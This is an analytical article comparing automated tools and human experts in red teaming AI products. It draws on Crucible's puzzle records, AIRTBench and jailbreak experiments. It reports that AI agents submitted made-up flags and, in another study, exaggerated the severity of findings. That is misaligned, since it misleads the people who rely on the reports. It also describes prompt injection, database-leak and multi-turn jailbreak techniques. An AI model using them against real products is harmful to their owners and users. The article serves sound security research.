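# Automated scanning and manual expert testing of AI products: what each finds

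## What scanners, automated attackers and expert testers do

Red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures. Companies use it on AI products, which are deployed applications built on an AI model. Such a product includes the developer's instructions to the model, the data and tools the model can use, and the ordinary software around them. Many AI products run on a language model, a program that generates text in response to text.

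A company can test its product with a program, a skilled person, or a hybrid workflow that divides the work between people and programs. An ordinary website will probably respond the same way if you attack it twice in the same way, but a generative AI system can answer the same input differently each time, as Microsoft (2024) noted when explaining why it had built a tool for its own testers. A tester therefore has to try each attack repeatedly, and doing that by hand for every type of harm is slow. Microsoft added that automation does not replace manual probing, which its testers still need for finding blind spots. Testers, researchers and vendors disagree about which work to automate and which to do by hand.

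### A support assistant and its layers

An online shop might have a support assistant that reads customers' emails, searches the order database and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The shop's software sends the email to a language model, together with the shop's standing instructions: be polite, refund up to $100 for goods that arrived damaged, and send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The model requests a search for the order, and the software runs it and returns the record. The model then requests a refund, the software issues it, and the model writes the customer an apology. Every layer of this system can fail, including the model, its instructions and the software that carries out its requests.

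| Layer | In the support assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model, perhaps rented from a provider | A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse |
| Instructions | The shop's refund rules and tone of voice | A customer argues the model into an exception, or gets it to reveal the rules |
| Retrieved data | Emails, order records, delivery notes | Text in an email steers the model |
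| Tools | Order search, refunds, outgoing mail | The search returns a stranger's address, or a refund goes to the wrong card |
| Ordinary software | Mail server, attachment reader, database, login | An out-of-date component lets an intruder in without any help from the model |

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as an email. The attack works because language models often fail to separate their operator's instructions from the data they are processing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), based on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, describes a case close to the shop's. A scammer emails someone whose assistant summarises their messages, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant output a malicious link.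 In the shop, the hidden instruction might ask for a refund on another person's order.

Whether that costs the shop money depends on the refund tool. If the tool's code checks that the order belongs to the sender and that the sum is within the limit, it will reject a bad refund even when an attacker has manipulated the model into requesting one. If the only check is a sentence in the model's instructions, nothing will stop a bad refund once the model requests it. The security consultancy NVISO built this flaw into a demonstration chatbot for its *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*. Ordinary users were allowed only to look up the weather, while administrators could also fetch documents and send mail. The program told the model each user's role, but no code enforced the difference, so an attacker only had to persuade the model.

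Flaws in the ordinary software can be just as serious. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI service for processing video ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could reach the service's internal resources by uploading a crafted file. The attachment reader in the shop's mail system could have a similar flaw.

### Four kinds of tester

Testers differ in how much they can do before somebody has to choose the next step. A scanner can do the least. It sends a prepared set of attacks to an AI product and records which ones worked. One well-documented example is the open-source program garak. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the program to Nmap, a network scanner that finds machines by sending packets and analysing the responses. Each of garak's probes targets one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts.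 The program's detectors then search the replies for telltale words or use a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories.

Against the support assistant, a scanner of this type would try known jailbreaks, instructions in unusual encodings and requests for malware or slurs, and it would list the ones that drew a suspicious reply. A small model may be unable to read an encoding such as base64, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, so attacking it that way would be wasted effort. A stock set of attacks also doesn't test whether this shop pays the right card, unless somebody adds that test. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a set plan can make an audit brittle and that it covers a limited part of what people might type.

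An automated attacker writes new attacks and changes them according to the target's replies. Microsoft's open-source toolkit PyRIT can do this. A person states a goal, a language model writes a first message, and a scorer rates the reply. The model uses the rating to write the next message, and the loop continues until it reaches the goal. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. With OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the attacks, the loop extracted the passwords of the first four levels. The attacker had an advantage because it kept a record of the whole exchange and Gandalf kept none. For the shop, someone would set the goal of getting a refund on an order that does not qualify. The program would open with a sad story and, after a refusal, might claim to be the shop's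 manager.

Unlike GPT-4o, which is a general-purpose model, an attacker model is a language model trained to attack other models. Derczynski and colleagues trained one for garak on conversations that had earlier led models to fail. The design of the conversation matters too. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) built an attacker that works over several turns because they thought most automated methods did not resemble the way ordinary users exploit a chatbot.

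An AI agent can take over the planning as well. The garak documentation describes a probe called Agent Breaker that starts from a description of the target's purpose and tools. If the description doesn't list the tools, the probe asks the target for them. It analyses each tool for weaknesses, writes attacks to fit and checks through conversation whether they worked. Such a program could find the shop's refund tool without anyone pointing to it. Checking through conversation is unreliable, though, because an assistant can say a refund is on its way when it hasn't issued one, or issue one without mentioning it, and only the payment ledger shows what happened.

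An expert tester is a skilled person who attacks a product by hand, with or without tools, and chooses the goals and methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the harm and work backwards to the attack. For the shop, that means asking who would steal refunds and how they would collect the money. The tester might open two customer accounts and write from one to request a refund on the other's order, then forge a delivery note, then send a malformed attachment to see how the mail software handles it. Expert attacks often run through several layers. In one operation, Microsoft's team used handwritten prompts in a language with little training data to identify a system's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to call those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data.

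### Who decides whether an attack mattered

A finding is a failure that a test has shown and that someone has judged to matter. Scanners and automated attackers rely on a judge to decide whether an attack worked. The judge may be a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model, and it can make mistakes. NVISO tested its demonstration chatbot with Promptfoo, an open-source tool in which one model writes attacks and another grades the replies. The grader rated 93.33% of outcomes safe, but manual review found a successful attack that it had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. The garak documentation recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, since successful attacks may be missed when one model fills several roles.

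*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors can distort a comparison. In its example, attackers truly break each of two systems half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each system correctly. If the judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms on one system and misses on the other, the measured success rates average 60% and 46%, even though the systems are equally weak. Comparisons between attack methods have the same problem. Some programs attack with strings of nonsense characters, which may confuse a model into producing replies that look harmful but aren't, and a judge may count these as successes. Anyone comparing machine-made attacks with human ones has to rule this out.

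Whether a successful attack matters depends on the application context: what the product is for, what it can reach and do, and who is harmed if it fails. A rude limerick from the support assistant is embarrassing. A $15 refund outside the rules may be theft, or it may be the sort of goodwill that the shop's human staff show every day, and nobody can tell which without knowing the shop's policy. Derczynski and colleagues even argue that an attack can take place only where the builder's intentions are explicit. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a key step after its testing campaigns is to determine whether the examples violate an existing policy or call for a new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models grade simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains explicit sexual content, but rely on human specialists for fields such as medicine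 and cybersecurity.

### What an attack success rate counts

Comparisons of testers often rely on an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Researchers count it per attempt, per scenario or per tester, and the three are not comparable. Suppose ten people each try the same ten scenarios against the support assistant, with ten attempts at each, for 1,000 attempts in total. Twenty attempts succeed, spread across four of the scenarios and seven of the people. The success rate is then 2% per attempt, 40% per scenario and 70% per tester.

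It is not always clear which of these a published figure measures. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the rate in jailbreak research usually counts the goals attackers reached rather than the attacks that worked, and that papers often leave the definition ambiguous. It can also be unclear whether a rate counts the attacker's successes or the chatbot's. NVISO reports a "73.3% success rate" after it switched to a stronger attack strategy, but the surrounding figures suggest that this is the share of cases in which the chatbot resisted the attack.

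Repetition explains much of the gap between the rate per attempt and the rate per scenario. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A hidden instruction that works in 5% of emails has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 emails.

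Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can distort a published result. One research team had reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but it had drawn 392 replies to each harmful request with its own method and kept the most promising, while the rival method got a single reply. Over 392 independent tries, an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat at a setting that makes replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Counting a request as a success if any one reply succeeds favours a program that makes thousands of attempts over a person who makes six careful ones.

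In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because attempts at the same scenario share its difficulty. If attacks always succeed in one of 20 scenarios and never in the other 19, the rate per attempt is again 5%, but 20 tries at each scenario will break only 5% of them, not 64%. Attempts that reuse one wording also tend to fail together, since a filter that stops the first will stop the rest. But an attacker that builds on earlier refusals may raise its chances as the test goes on, and the formula then understates them. A real shop might also lock the account after the third odd email.

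### How "automated" came to mean several things

Red teaming began as manual work. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to US military simulations of the 1960s, meant to anticipate Soviet threats. Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018. OpenAI engaged outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, and describes its earliest red teaming as primarily manual. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released a dataset of 38,961 attacks on language models and reported that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

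By then, language models were also being used as attackers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier to pick out offensive replies. The questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that work, raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues proposed the method as a complement to manual testing. Microsoft's testers had been writing scripts to test generative systems since 2022, and in February 2024 the company released them as the open-source tool PyRIT, reporting that one exercise on a Copilot product had taken hours instead of weeks. The paper on garak, another open-source tool, appeared that June. Promptfoo,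 founded in 2024, also began as an open-source project. In March 2026 OpenAI announced plans to buy the company, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said that work on the open-source project would continue.

The word "automated" now covers all of these. garak contains fixed prompts, a trained attacker model and an agent that searches for weaknesses on its own, while PyRIT has both a library of old jailbreaks and the adaptive loop. A reader can therefore learn little about a test from the tool's name alone. A 2025 study of the puzzle platform Crucible and OpenAI's 2026 experiment with GPT-Red both favour automation, but many working testers remain unconvinced. The two sides disagree partly because testers who complain about scanners and researchers who praise trained attacker models use "automated" for different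 programs.

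## What a puzzle platform's records show

Crucible is a free online platform where people practise attacking AI systems. Its puzzles use the capture-the-flag format from security competitions, in which the target holds a secret string, the flag, and a player who obtains it submits it for checking. Players can type messages into a chat window or write a program that sends them, and Crucible supplies sample Python code. Both groups attack the same targets, so the platform's records can be used to compare manual and automated attacks.

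Dreadnode, the security firm that runs the puzzle platform Crucible, published an analysis of its records in April 2025. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attack attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 puzzles over 400 days. Each attempt was a single message to the target, and only 1.97% succeeded. Users often kept trying, however, and solved the puzzle in 48.79% of the cases where they took one on. The median user sent 18 messages, while the busiest sent 37,698, more than a sixth of the total, and 41.1% of users never solved a puzzle.

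All 30 puzzles involve a language model. In the simplest, a chatbot has the flag in its instructions and is told to keep it secret. In others, the player must make a model produce an exact phrase, extract a long flag from a model that can only give short replies, or steer a model that has access to a database or a command line. Most of the targets ran on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, which were well behind the best models available at the time.

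### How the researchers told programs from people

Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs which users had automated their requests. They divided each user's activity on a puzzle into sessions, starting a new one after any pause of more than five minutes. In clear cases, they classed a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They labelled 7,603 sessions this way and reviewed another 159 themselves.

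They then trained a classifier on the labels. It relied most on the number of requests, followed by the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, reviewed the statistics and message text of sessions that the classifier rated as probably automated. A session counted as automated if either model flagged it. The final count was 868 of 19,823 sessions, or 4.38%. That is odd, because GPT-4o alone flagged 881, and the total under this rule cannot be lower than either model's own count. Claude 3.7 flagged only 580, so the two models disagreed about a large share of the cases.

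The automated group for each puzzle includes every user who had at least one automated session on it, even those who also typed by hand. Some of their programs tried every variation in turn, while others adjusted their messages according to the target's replies, so the programs could include both scanners and automated attackers. Because a person set up each program, the comparison is between people who used programs and people who didn't.

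The labelling rules affect how the manual and automated groups compare. Someone who types three messages, loses interest and leaves will nearly always count as a manual player who failed. Someone who types hundreds of messages at a steady pace may be labelled automated, and Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happened in some manual sessions. Both effects make the automated group look more successful. However, a program that wins within ten requests counts as manual, so the manual group may include some quick automated wins that make it look more successful.

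### The gap between the groups

The study covers 6,627 user-puzzle pairs, each one user working on one of 30 puzzles. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of automated pairs and 47.6% of manual pairs.

| How the user worked on the puzzle | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With a program and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
| With a program at any point (the two rows above together) | 347 | 69.5% |

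Mulla and colleagues conclude that a hybrid strategy may be best, with people thinking of promising attacks and programs trying out the variations. Their figures neither support nor refute this. The hybrid group did worse than the group that used only programs, but it probably contains many players whose first method had failed, since people who solve a puzzle quickly by one method have no reason to try another. A solution also counts for the hybrid group whichever method produced it.

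The automated group did better on 25 of the 30 puzzles. But on 17 of the puzzles it had fewer than ten players, so a single success can change its success rate by ten points or more.

The puzzle popcorn illustrates what Mulla and colleagues think automated attacks are good at. In it, a chatbot can query a cinema's database but must not reveal one hidden table, which contains the flag. One automated session sent 614 messages that varied the database commands, the comments inside them and the wording around them. Some refusals helped the attacker because they included error messages about the database. The successful attack put a misspelled version of the table's name in a comment and assured the model that the request was safe. The model replied that it could not permit the request, and then listed the table's contents. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have abandoned this approach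 after a few dozen failures.

The other example comes from the puzzle whatistheflag, in which a chatbot's instructions contain the flag. A player working by hand asked the model to invent a riddle and write only the answer, which the player described so that it matched the flag. This took 12 messages, each building on the earlier replies. Mulla and colleagues suggest that an automated system would have difficulty finding this approach.

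Two puzzles complicate the comparison. Whatistheflag is supposed to showcase human creativity, but every automated player solved it, compared with 71% of manual players. Only about four people tried popcorn by hand, so there are few manual attempts to compare with the 614-message attack.

### Effort

Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones, but these figures fit the data as averages per pair, not per session. At those rates, the 347 automated pairs and 6,280 manual pairs would total about 214,200 attempts, almost exactly the number in the data set. If the averages were per session, 868 sessions of 472.5 attempts would come to about 410,000, nearly twice that number. The automated pairs, 5% of all pairs, therefore accounted for about three quarters of the messages.

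Such a difference in effort could produce a gap even if the programs' messages were no better than people's. If every attempt had the overall 1.97% chance of success, independently of the rest, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once would be

after 8 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.0197)^8 ≈ 15%

after 472 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.0197)^472 > 99.9%

The actual gap, 47.6% against 69.5%, is much smaller than the calculated one, partly because attempts on the same puzzle are not independent. On the easiest puzzle, 28.14% of messages succeeded, and on the hardest, brig1, only 0.03% did. The average of 472.5 is probably a poor guide to the typical automated player, because a few users sent very many messages. The calculation therefore shows that effort could account for the whole gap, but not how much of it effort does account for.

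Manual players solved far more puzzles per message than automated players did, about one for every 17 messages compared with about one for every 680. Part of the difference comes from programs that kept running on puzzles almost nobody could solve. One such puzzle, brig1, received 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total, but only 14 people solved it.

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will leak a secret may not care that the program needed 680 messages, since sending them costs little. Being able to keep trying at low cost is an advantage, and Crucible's records are good evidence that it works against puzzles of this kind, but weak evidence that programs find attacks that equally persistent people would miss. To test that, researchers would have to compare programs and people after the same number of messages.

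Skill is harder to separate from the effect of automation. Mulla and colleagues estimate that 3–5% of users automated, or about 50 to 85 people. If that is right, the 347 automated pairs come from a small group who each tried several puzzles. People who write programs to attack language models probably know more about them than the average visitor, and might have done better than average by hand too.

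### Choice of puzzle

Automated and manual players might also have chosen different puzzles. Mulla and colleagues suspect that hard puzzles attract automation, since people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes, and that this may exaggerate automation's advantage on the hardest puzzles. Readers can check how much the choice of puzzle matters by using their results for each puzzle.

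The check estimates how manual players would have scored on the automated group's mix of puzzles. On puppeteer3, for example, there were about 32 automated players, and manual players succeeded 52% of the time, so 32 manual players would be expected to produce about 17 solutions. Across all 30 puzzles, the same calculation gives about 164 solutions from 343 player-puzzle pairs, or 48%. (The number of pairs falls slightly short of 347 because the published percentages are rounded.) Manual players scored 47.6% on the puzzles they chose themselves. By that measure, the automated players' puzzles were about as hard as the manual players' puzzles, so the choice of puzzle does not explain the gap.

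About 85% of the people who tried the puzzle popcorn and 48% of those who tried deeptweak counted as automated, compared with a few per cent on most other puzzles. No manual player solved either, but only about 21 tried. Without these two puzzles, the automated group scores about 72% and manual players would score about 54% on the same mix of puzzles, which reduces the gap from 22 percentage points to 18.

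The most likely remaining explanations are effort, skill, and any advantage the programs had in the quality of their attacks. The published figures can't separate these because they don't compare players of equal determination or ability.

### Figures that conflict

The paper contains several inconsistencies that matter to anyone quoting it. For example, Mulla and colleagues describe 5.2% in one place as the share of users who automated and in another as the share of attacks, but it is the share of pairs (347 of 6,627). Automation accounted for about 76% of messages.

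The paper also reports that successful manual attempts were "5.2 times faster" in median cases, but the medians it gives, 11.6 minutes for automated solutions and 1.5 minutes for manual ones, differ by a factor of nearly eight. It explains that the comparison is biased in any case, because people solve easy puzzles by hand and write programs for harder ones.

The times for individual puzzles are more confusing. Mulla and colleagues report that popcorn took 82 minutes with automation and 167 manually, but their table lists no manual solution of popcorn. They also report that manual players solved whatistheflag4 6.7 times faster, in 3.9 minutes against 25.8, yet the averages in their table are 321.4 hours for manual players and 0.6 hours for automated ones. Both could be true if the first pair of times are medians, because the researchers measured from a user's first message to the successful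 one, including breaks. A few people who came back weeks later would greatly raise the average without changing the median. But the researchers also give whatistheflag4 as an example of a puzzle that calls for systematic exploration, and elsewhere they write that automation is faster at such puzzles.

Mulla and colleagues note that some puzzles have only one or two automated solutions, too few to compare solving times, and that Crucible's users may not represent security researchers in general. More users came from Singapore than from any other country, partly because of events held there, and an official competition there had used the platform.

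Dreadnode also has an interest in the outcome. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the firm has built an agent that chooses and runs attacks from a goal written in plain language. That doesn't make the 69.5% wrong, and Dreadnode itself published the tables that provide much of the evidence against a strong reading of it. But its headline figures favour automation, and it gives much less attention to the confounding effect of effort.

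### AI agents on the same puzzles

People directed every program in Crucible's records. Two months later, a largely overlapping team tested language models working without human direction. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 70 Crucible puzzles, which included data analysis problems as well as attacks on chatbots and image classifiers. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run Python code. It received the same description and starter code as a human player and had up to 100 steps to find the flag. Nearly every model had ten runs at each puzzle.

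Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer, solved 43 of the 70 puzzles (61%) at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 puzzles and succeeded in 34.3% of its runs, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B solved none. Twenty-four puzzles were not solved by any model. Claude succeeded in 62% of its runs on prompt injection puzzles, the largest group, but in only 26% on puzzles that required it to exploit the system around a model.

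In one respect this is stronger evidence for automation than the Crucible study, because the skill of the person who wrote the attack program no longer explains the result. The agents still depended on software that Dreadnode had built around them, but nobody helped them with individual puzzles. They were also cheap. A successful run by Claude cost $0.77 on average, and each solution cost $14.29 with failed runs included.

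The comparison with people is much weaker. Dawson and colleagues found that agents took minutes to solve puzzles that took people hours or days, and that they were more than 5,000 times faster on hard puzzles. Dreadnode repeats that figure in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). On the puzzle turtle, Claude needed 8.9 minutes and people averaged 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days. An average that long makes sense only if, as in the Crucible study, the clock ran through nights, weekends and weeks when the player had forgotten about the puzzle. The median manual solution in that study took a minute and a half, although easy puzzles pull that figure down.

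The agents' times also leave out their failed runs. Claude solved turtle in one run out of ten, and the 8.9 minutes covers only that run. A company that wanted the flag would have had to pay for the failed runs too. Across all puzzles, Claude's failed runs averaged 110 messages, compared with 26 for its successful ones.

Dawson and colleagues also describe the success rates of agents and people as comparable. For the 27 puzzles where they report how many people tried and how many succeeded, the average success rate is about 45% for people and about 47% for Claude. But the human rate is the share of people who solved a puzzle, with unlimited attempts and time, while Claude's rate is the share of runs that succeeded. People as a group solved all 27 puzzles, while Claude solved 19 with ten runs per puzzle and the 12 models together solved 22.

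The "human" figures include anyone who used a program, which for popcorn seems to be nearly everyone who succeeded, so they do not measure manual work either. The table below therefore takes its manual and automated rates from Mulla and colleagues, and Claude's results from Dawson and colleagues. The first two results columns count players and the last counts runs, so the table shows where each approach had trouble but does not rank them.

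| Target | Manual players who succeeded | Automated players who succeeded | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a flag in its instructions (whatistheflag) | 71% | 100% of about 20 | 100% |
| Chatbot with safety rules to get around (bear4) | 84% | 95% of about 40 | 100% |
| Chatbot that guards information in its instructions (extractor) | 33% | 27% of about 15 | 0% |
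| Chatbot with a database (popcorn) | 0% of about 4 | 50% of about 22 | 0% |
| Chatbot with a database (librarian) | 41% | 25% of about 4 | 0% |
| Assistant that writes code (turtle) | 8% | 75% of about 4 | 10% |
| Agent with external tools (brig1) | 4% | 6% of about 16 | 0% |

Claude reliably beat chatbots that only had to keep a secret or refuse a request, with exceptions such as extractor. It solved neither of the database puzzles, though a player's program had solved one of them on its 614th message. That program presumably had advantages Claude lacked, including an author who could look at the refusals and decide what to vary next.

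Dreadnode last updated its public data set in June 2025, so it contains no runs by later models, and stronger ones may well solve puzzles that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The human baseline is a more lasting problem, because Crucible's visitors include professionals, students and people who left after three messages. Beating their average doesn't show that a model can beat an expert tester. A co-author of Dreadnode's 2026 paper told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform the firm's newer agent at some kinds of work.

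### What a known answer leaves out

Flags help researchers because they make scoring certain. Crucible checks each submission cryptographically, so no keyword rule or language model has to decide whether an attack worked. This avoids the errors that such judges introduce into other comparisons of attack methods.

The flag also helps the program. A player's script can search every reply for a string of the right form and stop when it finds one, so sending 614 messages takes no more of the player's attention than sending six. In the puppeteer puzzles, where the goal is to make a model produce a particular phrase, the program can measure how close each reply came and keep whatever worked best. Few real products provide such a signal. Crucible's designers decided in advance what counts as success and how to check for it, but someone testing the online shop's support assistant would have to decide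 what counts as a bad outcome and write a check for it, perhaps one that reads the payment ledger. A program could then try thousands of messages.

The agents in *AIRTBench* needed Crucible to check their flags. Across all models, they submitted 73,182 wrong ones, including 803 in a single run by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some were plainly made up. Crucible rejected each one immediately, and the agent carried on. An agent testing a real product has no such check, so its mistakes might end up in a report for somebody to verify.

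Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* offers some direct evidence of this, although it concerns websites, not AI products. Irregular, a firm that evaluates how well AI models can hack, found that flags gave its agents an unambiguous sign of success. Without that sign, the agents tended to report false positives, exaggerate the severity of minor findings and confuse meaningful access with noise.

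A puzzle also guarantees that there is something to find. A player who has failed 500 times on popcorn knows that the hidden table exists and that there is probably a way to reach it, which is a good reason to let the program keep running. A company testing its own assistant has no such guarantee. After 500 failures, the product may be secure or the company may have tried the wrong attack, and a tester has to judge which is more likely and where to look next.

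Crucible's records also leave out severity. Every flag counts as one solution, whereas the harm from a successful attack on a real product depends on how the product is used. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that automated tools are useful when an exercise has a clear scope, but that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective. At GRT 2, a weekend red-teaming event, judges evaluated every submitted report by hand.

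Finally, a puzzle ends at the first success. The 69.5% and the 61% both measure whether an attacker got in by any route, so finding five ways to the same flag would score no higher than finding one. A company fixing its product needs to know about all five, because closing one leaves the other four open.

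## Experiments that set people and programs on the same targets

Crucible's records don't show whether attackers succeeded because their attacks were better or because they kept trying. A controlled experiment can distinguish these explanations better, because the researchers choose the targets and apply one rule for success. People beat programs in an experiment published in August 2024 and, less clearly, in another published in October 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI reported the opposite result, with its attacker model GPT-Red succeeding in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

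### Conversations against single messages, 2024

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, attacked four methods of making a language model refuse harmful requests, all applied to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. They tried to get answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard list that covers cybercrime, misinformation, harassment, and chemical and biological hazards.

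Most of the human attackers had already tested at least three leading language models before release, and at least six people worked on each defence. They used a chat window, saw the model's full replies and could send as many messages as they liked, but each had no more than 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third took over if a reviewer rejected the result.

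The programs were six automated attacks from the research literature, run at their default settings. Each delivered its attack in a single message. Four used only the model's output, while the other two also used its internal weights, which the people could not see.

Li and colleagues held the people to a slightly stricter standard than the programs. A human attack counted only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all judged the reply harmful, and GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the attacks that reviewers had approved. An automated attack needed only GPT-4o and one reviewer to agree.

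| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (reported by its makers) | 0% (reported by its makers) |

Even though the last column counts a request as broken if any program broke it, people were 20 to 65 percentage points ahead on the three defences where Li and colleagues tested both. They did not run the programs against CYGNET, and they warn against comparing its figures directly.

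Most of the human lead probably came from sending several messages. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one message, and none of the programs could send more than one. RR made the model produce gibberish whenever certain words came up. One tester reported asking innocent questions to compile a list of those words, then starting again and setting up substitutes for them with the model.

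Li and colleagues also had people and programs attack a model treated with a technique meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. The human testers had no technical background in the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers allowed 240 hours in total for 43 questions. The testers again beat the six programs combined, by 25.6 points. They succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defences, because their skill at manipulating models did not fully make up for their lack of subject knowledge.

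The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells red teaming, so the result suited their employer. Even so, they wrote that their figures were not a one-to-one comparison and did not prove that human red teaming is superior. The people had a time limit and the programs had a computation limit, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

Much of this is now out of date. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that works through conversation, because its code was not yet public. Other conversational attack programs soon followed, including Pavlova and colleagues' GOAT. A year later, a much stronger program also broke the defence that had held up best against people.

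### Adaptive programs and a crowd, 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attributed these low rates to testing with stock attacks or weak programs, so they adapted their own attacks to each defence and gave them large budgets.

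Nasr and colleagues used three types of automated attack. One of them, the gradient attack, uses a model's internals to calculate which pieces of text to change. They consider it unreliable and tried it only on RPO, a defence that adds a protective instruction to the model's prompt, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model sends a message, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each target and used the scores to update the attacker. They gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The attacker's success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. Against Circuit Breakers, it succeeded on every HarmBench request.

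Circuit Breakers comes from the same paper as RR, the defence that the six programs of 2024 together broke on only 8.3% of requests. The two experiments differ in budget and scoring, so 8.3% and 100% are not directly comparable, but the rise suggests that much of the human lead in 2024 came from the weakness of the programs.

In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, writes eight variants of an attack at a time, and another model scores them from 1 to 10. Gemini then uses the more promising variants, along with the target's responses, to write the next batch, up to a limit of 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues ran this attack in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an AI agent does office and travel tasks and the attacker hides text in the material it reads. AgentDojo comes with a stock attack, the kind a scanner would send.

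| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
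| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A company that tested GPT-5 Mini only with the stock attack would have found nothing wrong, but the search attack broke the model in about half to four fifths of cases. This gap between two programs is as large as most gaps between people and programs in these experiments.

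The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They typed their hidden text into a box, watched the agent's reasoning and tool use, and learned whether the attack had worked. Software judged the attacks, and human judges heard appeals. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, so in that respect they had less information than the programs.

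Nasr and colleagues found 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack had tried. At least one contestant broke each scenario, while the search attack broke 20 (69%) within 800 queries. Most of the nine it missed were probably on GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini, because it had much more trouble with GPT-5 Mini than with Gemini.

However, the 100% is a group result. Usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, and one success was enough for the group to break it, even if nearly everyone else failed. The search attack ran once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect it would do considerably better with several independent runs.

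Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. This comparison with individuals is more useful than the crowd's 100% to a company deciding whether to hire one tester or run one program, but three people are too few to settle the question, and they spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios.

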